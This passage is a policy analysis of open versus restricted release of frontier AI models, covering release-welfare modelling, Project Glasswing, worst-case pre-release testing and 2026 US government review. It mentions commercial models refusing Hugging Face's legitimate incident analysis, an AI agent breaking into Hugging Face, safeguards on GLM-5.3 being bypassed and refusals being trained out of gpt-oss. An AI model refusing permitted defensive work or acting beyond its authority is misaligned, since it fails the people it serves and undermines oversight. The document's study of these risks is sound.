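In Commey's baseline, the defender-first window scores slightly better than safeguarded open weights. Commey also compared the policies under 2,048 combinations of 13 assumptions. Welfare in the table has no natural unit, and numbers closer to zero are better.

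| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it is best | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window | −1.07 | 31.3% | Fairly high opportunistic misuse, with large benefits from eventual release |
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.11 | 43.6% | Moderate misuse, fast adversaries, and many defenders who use the model well |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18.3% | Severe misuse and slow adversaries |
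| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.96 | 6.8% | Very little misuse for safeguards to prevent |

The shares depend on the range Commey allowed for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded open weights.

In Commey's model, the case for keeping weights private depends more on opportunistic misuse than on how quickly adversaries find substitutes. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse was lowest and 38% when it was highest. It was best in 25% when adversaries were slowest to find substitutes and 13% when they were fastest. The case also depends heavily on the benefits of wide access. As Commey raised these from lowest to highest, the share of combinations in which controlled access was best fell from 31.5% to 6.5%.

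One weakness is that "controlled access" covers everything from a handful of approved partners to a hosted service. Commey assumes that defenders participate only 18% as much under it as they do with open weights. Most frontier models reach the public through hosted services that anyone can pay for. These could reach many more defenders while the provider continued to monitor users, though they would also let in more opportunists. Adding public hosted access as a fifth policy would make the comparison much more useful.

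### When one release reaches everyone

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. That assumption fits theft or a secret training programme, but not a foreign open release, which anyone can download on the same day.

An opportunist who had been waiting for an American model could, for example, use GLM-5.3 instead. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported on August 14 that Z.ai would hold back the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners used it. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts.

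Suppose that 0.60 of each of Commey's rates, 0.95 and 0.70, comes from foreign open releases that reach all three groups at once. Spies and defenders still gain 39% and 50% from immediate release, because their average waits don't change. Opportunists' substitute rate rises from zero to 0.60, so release adds about 55% for them after a year instead of nearly 100%.

Shared releases also reduce the chance that spies will have a substitute while defenders have none. At one year, that chance is 15%, compared with 30% when the times are independent. Foreign open models thus weaken both sides' arguments, because withholding an American model delays opportunists for less time and is less likely to leave defenders facing a better-equipped enemy.

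The measured lag between a closed model and a comparable open one is six and a half months. If that lag were reliable, immediate release would give everyone the capability six and a half months sooner and add nothing afterwards. The debate would then be only about what attackers and defenders could do in that time.

An organisation may be able to download a model but lack the hardware to run it. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, which an intelligence service can afford and a small hospital can't. The hospital could rent access from a host, but so could a criminal. When Commey added delays in getting the model running to the baseline, immediate safeguarded release beat a defender-first window only if defenders got the model working sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

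Foreign releases may also depend on American ones. Alibaba has trained its models on Claude's answers, according to Anthropic, so withholding a model from the public altogether could slow the substitutes down. Commey's rates do not change with the policy, which probably makes withholding look somewhat less effective than it is.

### Attack and defence in cyber security

In cyber security, attackers and defenders both begin by finding flaws in software. Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argues in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that openness has consistently favoured defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated. With early access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. A program's owner can search new code for flaws before anyone else sees it, and one fix can protect every user.

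After defenders find a flaw, however, they still have to confirm it, write and test a fix, and get people to install it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works. The fix can also reveal the flaw, since anyone who reads the changed code can try to work out what was wrong.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this danger on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. They gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and told it to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, and no provider's safeguards stopped it. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

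The experiment was more complicated than those figures show. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including preparation. Their attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser cost about as much in total and failed. Even so, a freely available model could successfully attack Firefox a few months after Mozilla had used Mythos Preview to find hundreds of flaws in it.

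Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its own internal research models. Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but Commey reports that the commercial models it tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands. Its staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is one incident, and Hugging Face did not name the models that refused, but it shows that hosted models may refuse to help a defender during an attack. Providers can reduce this risk by approving security staff in advance.

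Low prices probably matter more to opportunists than to states. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far. The difference would add up for a criminal trying thousands of targets, but an intelligence service would hardly notice it. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported security researchers' concern that GLM-5.2 was making advanced hacking cheaper and easier to get.

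Whether wide access helps therefore depends on the defender. It helps companies that own their code, have staff to fix it and can update users' machines within days. Organisations that update slowly, such as many hospitals and water systems, are worse off during the months when everyone can find flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicts that important software will eventually be much harder to attack, and calls the period before then risky. This is plausible, but nobody has yet measured whether wider access leads to fewer successful attacks.

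### Attack and defence in biology

There is much less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that had both beneficial and harmful uses. If that is typical, restricting American models would gain little more time in biology than in cybersecurity.

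The time gained by withholding a model might be more valuable in biology, though. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, whereas a defence against a new virus could take years, as Amodei argued. Fewer defenders also need the most dangerous abilities in biology. Vaccine laboratories and public health agencies could get approved access, whereas software defence depends on thousands of scattered maintainers. In Commey's terms, open release would add less protection in biology, and a single opportunist could do more harm.

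A model can answer an attacker's questions about a pathogen, but the attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make one. Success on a computer-based test does not show that a novice could make one. The case for withholding dangerous abilities is stronger in biology than in cyber security, but it rests on reasoning about how fast defenders can respond and how much harm an attack could do, with little measurement to support it.

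### What a defender-first window has to achieve

Giving defenders a model early is meant to strengthen defence without helping attackers. This works only if defenders protect their systems before adversaries obtain a substitute and before the developer releases the model to the public. Otherwise, attackers can use the same abilities against unprotected systems.

In Commey's formula, the chance of success within a window of τ years is μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − *e*^(−(μ+λ)τ)), where μ is the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place and λ is the yearly rate at which adversaries find substitutes. The first column below uses Commey's baseline, in which protection takes about five months on average and a substitute takes about a year. The second assumes that protection takes a year and a substitute takes six months, which is closer to the measured cyber lag.

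| Length of window | Chance of success, Commey's baseline | Chance of success, slower defenders and faster adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 4% |
| 3 months | 42% | 18% |
| 6 months | 60% | 26% |
| 1 year | 70% | 32% |
| No limit | 72% | 33% |

Doubling the window from six months to a year achieves little, because many adversaries have found an alternative by then. Helping defenders work faster achieves more. In the second column, cutting the average time to protection from a year to three months would raise the chance of success within six months from 26% to 63%.

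Z.ai's two weeks with selected partners would be far too short to repair much of the world's software on either set of assumptions, though it might have been enough to test the model's safeguards.

### Project Glasswing

The largest known defender-first programme, Project Glasswing, began on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview instead of releasing it to the public. The programme started with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that it later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

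Within about a month, according to Anthropic, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated most serious. About 91% were real, and 62% deserved the high rating.

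Fixing them was much slower. By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The number fixed was also low partly because the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before anyone publishes it had barely begun.

Few of the flaws had been fixed by September, still. That month, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings, which marked 202 of 26,153 (0.8%) as fixed. Anthropic's own dashboard gave 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two numbers. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings.

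The 0.8% figure makes the programme look worse than it was. More than 23,000 of the findings were not in the ledger, mostly because people had not finished checking them, and some will turn out to be mistakes or duplicates. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the roughly 2,300 findings that they had received and Anthropic had not withdrawn. The count also appears to leave out flaws that partners fixed in their own products, such as Mozilla's 271. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, but the figures come from Anthropic's ledger.

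Schneier is more suspicious in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejecting the idea that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and objecting that Anthropic has withheld the details and asked for trust. The first point has some support. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but until it publishes them, outsiders cannot tell how many of the flaws the partners would have found without Mythos.

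Glasswing had given defenders a head start of nearly five months by the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. Large partners that could repair their own products used it well. But most of the open-source flaws were still unfixed, so the head start was too short for the projects that contained them. Attackers using GLM-5.3 may never find many of those flaws, since a weaker model may miss what Mythos Preview found.

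Fewer results are available for similar programmes. OpenAI's Daybreak also gives defenders early access to frontier models, but there are no comparable figures on how many flaws they have fixed as a result. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted findings and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. Gold Eagle addresses the right bottleneck, but Commey notes that the announcement included no repair times or evidence of reduced harm.

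In May, Anthropic reported that customers of Claude Security, a tool for checking and repairing code, had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview, but any business customer could use it. These customers fixed far more flaws in three weeks than open-source maintainers had fixed from Anthropic's reports in the first weeks of Glasswing, though the flaws may have been less serious, and the customers were repairing their own code, which is quicker than sending reports to volunteers. For many defenders, a good model that they can use on their own code may be more useful than a better one that only somebody else can use.

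## Whether tests before release can find the worst use

If some models are to be restricted, somebody has to decide which ones. Amodei wants every sufficiently capable model tested before release, and the signers of Nvidia's letter also endorse rigorous evaluation. Their agreement helps with that decision only if tests can reveal what the worst users could do with a model.

### Ordinary tests and worst-case tests

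In an ordinary safety test, testers send dangerous requests to a model in the form that customers will get and count how often it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that Google and Meta reported such results for earlier open models. A refusal rate helps to predict what a casual user will get, but not what someone could do after downloading the weights and training the refusals away.

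In a worst-case test, the tester assumes a skilled, well-funded user who has removed the model's safeguards and trained it further for harm. The result can be the opposite of that from a test of the model as released. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored zero on a set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI researchers removed the refusals and trained it further on biology, it outscored human experts on the same questions.

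### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues worked at OpenAI and ran their study to help the company decide whether to publish gpt-oss. They imagined an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist data, and had millions of dollars to spend on computing, but could not build an equally good model from scratch. Then they played the attacker, using OpenAI's best training methods.

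Wallace and colleagues made one version of the model that hardly ever refused requests, and trained others specifically for biology and cyber security. They trained the biology version on searching the web and answering specialist questions. They trained the cyber version on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a hacker breaks into a small system to find a hidden piece of text, and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

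Their first comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" risk. In biology, OpenAI's safety policy defines High as being able to give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. Their second comparison was with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to estimate marginal risk.

In biology, the specially trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web search. It answered written questions well but was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

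In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, and none of the models completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. For example, the model managed its time badly and dropped promising approaches too early.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the specially trained versions did not reach the High capability level, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On most of the biology tests, another open model already did about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to what people could do in biology but would not advance the frontier much, and OpenAI published the weights.

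The study probably overstates the marginal risk, because Wallace and colleagues trained only gpt-oss for harm and tested the Chinese models largely unmodified. But it may understate what gpt-oss could do in absolute terms. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used simple tools, and most of their biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task.

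A state could do better than OpenAI on several of these points. An intelligence service may have a private stock of software flaws, records of its own successful break-ins, and years to work on the problem, though OpenAI presumably knows more than most such services about training models. The study is least reassuring about a country such as North Korea, which has experienced state hackers but no leading AI developer.

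### Describing the attacker in advance

Zhang proposes that developers describe the attackers they have in mind before they test an open-weight model, much as medical researchers register a trial's plan before running it. The proposal uses six attributes, which the second column of the table below applies to the gpt-oss study. The third column is an illustration, not an estimate for any particular service.

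| Attribute | Attacker in the gpt-oss study | A large intelligence service |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Strong machine-learning skills | Similar, perhaps with less experience of frontier models |
| Prior domain knowledge | Able to collect specialist data | Weapons scientists and professional hackers on staff |
| Organisational capacity | Not specified | Hundreds of people |
| Operational infrastructure | Strong systems for training models | The same, plus servers for covert operations |
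| Financial capacity | Millions of dollars for computing | Far more |
| Time horizon | Not specified | Years |

Few developers are this specific. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve companies in April 2026. The start-up Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish strong open models, have said little in public about which attackers they worry about.

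These details can change a test's result. An attacker with more time and money can make more attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional hacking challenge to solve 75% of them. Somebody searching published code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but somebody breaking into a live network probably couldn't, because the failures would attract attention.

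Readers can see from a profile what a test left out, but the profile can't supply the missing expertise. A company that writes "large intelligence service" in the profile still has to imitate one, though the NSA's classified benchmarks may help it do so. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic still offered the model to the public through hosted access.

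### The Zero Energy test

The hardest published test of AI hacking so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building. AISI had deliberately left a way into its earlier networks, but it worked with the security firm SpecterOps to secure this one and planted no route for the models to find. AISI published results for three OpenAI models on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

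| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Without human help, the two Astra models formed theories about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier networks.

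The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference, since a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. Testing without safeguards was reasonable because the aim was to measure the models' full ability. It is also the right way to judge what would happen if someone published or stole the weights.

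The test was in one respect harder for the model than a real attack by a hostile service, which would have experts to step in when the model got stuck. AISI thought the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

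### How soon a reassuring result expires

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but the next major model OpenAI finished could break into a well-secured network. An official who had relied on Sol's result to rule out such an attack would have been wrong. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". Claude Mythos Preview had only in April become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

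The change looks less sudden on a test with many separate tasks. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 226 hacking challenges (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%).

Such improvements have a larger effect in a long attack because one failed step can ruin it. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model got each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the attack only 3% of the time. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. A model that always fails may therefore need only a modest improvement to succeed regularly. Testers learn more if they also record how far the model got.

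UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average in The Last Ones, a multi-step cyberattack test, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Testers can easily miss a rare success like that. A model that succeeds one time in twenty would fail all of its first ten attempts about 60% of the time.

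AISI and CAISI published their findings on July 23, four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They also found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Neither agency could make Moonshot, a Chinese company, delay the release, but the test gave defenders some warning.

### Removing dangerous material from training

If tests may miss dangerous abilities, a developer can try to keep a model from acquiring them. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the company removed cyber material from the model's training text and practice tasks while trying to preserve its general programming skills.

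Moonshot says it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, but the effect was small. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

Moonshot's stated aim, however, was only to avoid publishing weights that raised the limit of what open models could do in cyber security. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the unfiltered Kimi would have set a new high and the released one did not. The cuts worked if the standard is marginal risk, but they did not make the model safe in absolute terms, since a score of 81% would hardly deter a hostile service.

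Filtering training data is difficult in cyber security because finding a flaw takes much the same skill as writing good code. It might work better in biology, where the most dangerous knowledge consists partly of specific facts about pathogens. But when OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this cut.

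Halving the data is much less thorough than removing it, so this does not contradict the research that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which filtering worked well against tampering. But a state may be able to put much of the missing material back. Wallace and colleagues did not try that with gpt-oss, and they list it as a way an attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

### Abilities that grow after release

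Even a well-tested model may have abilities that nobody has yet brought out, which Zelikow and colleagues call a "capability overhang". People can reach these abilities in several ways after release.

Attackers can do more with a model without changing its weights. Better software around the model can divide a long attack among several copies, keep track of what each has found, and connect them to specialist hacking tools. Attackers can also combine several models or, as computing gets cheaper, make more attempts for the same money.

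Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen something like this in practice. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC reported in November 2026 that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. It attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to software designed to test defences, which they were combining with cheap open models or illegally resold access to hosted ones. But the NCSC also said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new capability. The tools seem to have let them attack more often but not more skilfully.

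Further training can add much more. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of extra training, and it came out about three months later. On Moonshot's test, that training raised the score from 33.3% to 90.5% before the cuts. Testers who examined Kimi K3 in July could not have measured this improvement.

OpenAI's study had found that extra cyber training hardly helped gpt-oss. The models and tests differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but the amount of training probably explains part of the gap. Wallace and colleagues used 264 challenges and at most a few million dollars' worth of computing, while Moonshot is a leading developer that was building its next product. A criminal group could not repeat Moonshot's training, but a state with enough chips and skilled staff might be able to, starting from the published weights.

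### What a test result can justify

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang cites this as a blind spot of testing before release. Still, passing a good test is evidence of safety. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test detects the ability 80% of the time and never raises false alarms, a pass lowers the chance to about 5%. If it detects the ability only half the time, a pass lowers the chance to about 11%.

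Whether 5% is low enough to publish the weights depends on how bad the harm could be and on what attackers can already get. The result should also leave a margin for improvements from later training and tools. Kimi's improvement suggests that this margin would have to be large in cyber security, and that few models near the frontier would pass. The argument for releasing models near the frontier openly therefore has to rest mainly on marginal risk, as it partly did for gpt-oss.

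A model that does alarmingly well in a worst-case test may still be suitable for hosted access, but the developer then also has to test how well the safeguards hold. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported setting stricter limits for accounts it considered risky. Safeguard tests can also mislead, and in June 2026 people disputed whether the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 had failed. But a provider that hosts the model can still respond if its safeguards fail.

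If the safeguards are not good enough for public release, the developer can restrict access to selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The reason for such a restriction can weaken quickly. By early May, less than a month after Anthropic announced the programme, AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level hacking challenges. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

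A test result can justify delaying a release when the time will be put to use, for example to let testers finish their work, the developer repair a safeguard, or defenders fix flaws the model has found. The developer or agency that orders the delay should say what it is waiting for and set a date for another test. That test should include any new tools and compare the model with others available by then.

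## Government review of models before release in 2026

The Trump administration first set out a procedure for reviewing models before their release on June 2, 2026, when the president signed Executive Order 14409. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the order was a response to the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. In early May, officials were considering a formal government role in vetting all new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reported that some of them wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them. As written, the order follows this milder approach.

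### What the order provides

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in four steps.

1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber work, and set a threshold.
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on passes the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting White House officials and CISA. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
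3. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Under a further clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

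The threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. The case for withholding dangerous abilities is nonetheless stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

An earlier draft gave the government 90 days for review. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the cut to 30 days did much to win over sceptical companies. The best open-weight models were three or four months behind the best closed ones in 2026, so a 90-day review could have used up most of a developer's lead. A 30-day review uses up about a quarter to a third. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but probably too short to develop ones as demanding as Zero Energy, which took months to build.

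The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, though press reports often described it as a wait before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves. Just Security points out that a developer and the government could keep a model within that group indefinitely.

The order also tells CISA to help state and local governments and essential services, such as small-town hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". The administration thus accepted part of the case for wide access, that small organisations are less safe without the strongest models. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets, which leaves it unclear who will pay for these tools. A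 rural hospital without security staff would also need somebody to run the model and act on what it finds.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The government began restricting a release before the framework existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described it as the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

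OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on those terms the next day. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". The security news site teiss reported that Altman accepted extensive safety testing but wrote on X that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI also said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its own strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

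On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. GPT-5.6 became generally available the next day, 13 days after the limited release. The German broadcaster DW quoted OpenAI as saying it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Thirteen days is too short for defenders to repair much software, though it may be long enough for more testing. The only reported reason for the request was security concerns, so outsiders can't judge whether the delay achieved its purpose. Michelle De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the episode also left open when the review period starts, what justifies an extension, and what happens when time runs out.

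### The unpublished framework

Officials had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 a White House official told Axios that they had met the deadline, but would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials presented the final version to a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies have been working partly from memory.

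The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official answered that the administration did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not define either of the last two terms. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. By September, a source had told Axios that the government was in effect trusting developers to know when they were making a frontier model.

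The framework also limits which employees can use a model during the review, and requires secure storage and detailed logs. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes the limits to mean that a developer's own staff might lose access. If so, the review would cover internal use, unlike most proposals for testing before release. The limits may instead apply to government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders when agencies receive a company's model.

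The framework exempts open-weight models and rules out restrictions on open models that are already public. The administration therefore reviews only models that a provider can still shut off, which is nearly the reverse of Zelikow and colleagues' presumption against publishing untested frontier weights.

There are practical reasons to exempt open-weight models. The U.S. government can't make Chinese companies such as Moonshot or Z.ai submit a model, and American open models have been well behind the frontier. But the exemption would be hard to defend if an American company were about to publish weights as capable as the best closed models. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told industry in August they were considering adding open-weight models to the review.

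The next major launch, of GPT-6 Astra in September, looked different from that of GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model first to organisations in its Daybreak programme and planned to offer it to paying customers within days. OpenAI had already slowed the release to add safety tests after concluding that the model might reach its "Critical" level for cyber security, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Because the framework is secret, the public can't tell what part, if any, government review played.

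On September 1, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government soon handed over 132 pages but had blacked out nearly all the substance (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The two sides reached an agreement later in September, but by early November the White House cyber office was declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

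### Whether the review is a licence

The review is legally voluntary. The order cites no statute under which officials could punish a company for refusing, and Just Security expects that courts would quickly block a permit requirement without a statutory basis. The administration answers its critics by pointing to the order's disclaimer and saying that it is working with many companies besides the three that saw the draft. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI also described its limited launch as voluntary.

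Critics focus on what would happen to a company that refused review. When the president signed the order, Dean Ball, who helped write the administration's AI Action Plan, argued that it actually created an involuntary preapproval system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the limited GPT-5.6 launch, he wrote that events had proved him right. He added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

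The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues from the order of events that the government has created a licensing system. Ten days after the president disclaimed any licensing requirement, the government forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a request to limit its launch and then waited for approval. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it argues that the steps together create a licensing system, though no single one does, because that action serves as a threat to other developers. It also fears favouritism, and gives the hypothetical example of officials secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee.

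Adam Conner, who wrote that article, made a similar case in October in Lawfare, a publication on national security law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the review a "de facto" licensing system and lists what was still unknown, including which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. People with quite different politics share his view. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration was creating a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" that might be more burdensome than Biden's policy.

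The evidence that OpenAI acted under threat is circumstantial, and OpenAI also had good reason to cooperate because it wanted a say in the framework. The clearest test would be for a company to decline a review and release its model anyway. Still, "licensing" fairly describes what the leading developers of closed models went through in June and July 2026, when they waited for officials to approve both the launch and the customers. The term does not apply to companies that publish open weights or make weaker models.

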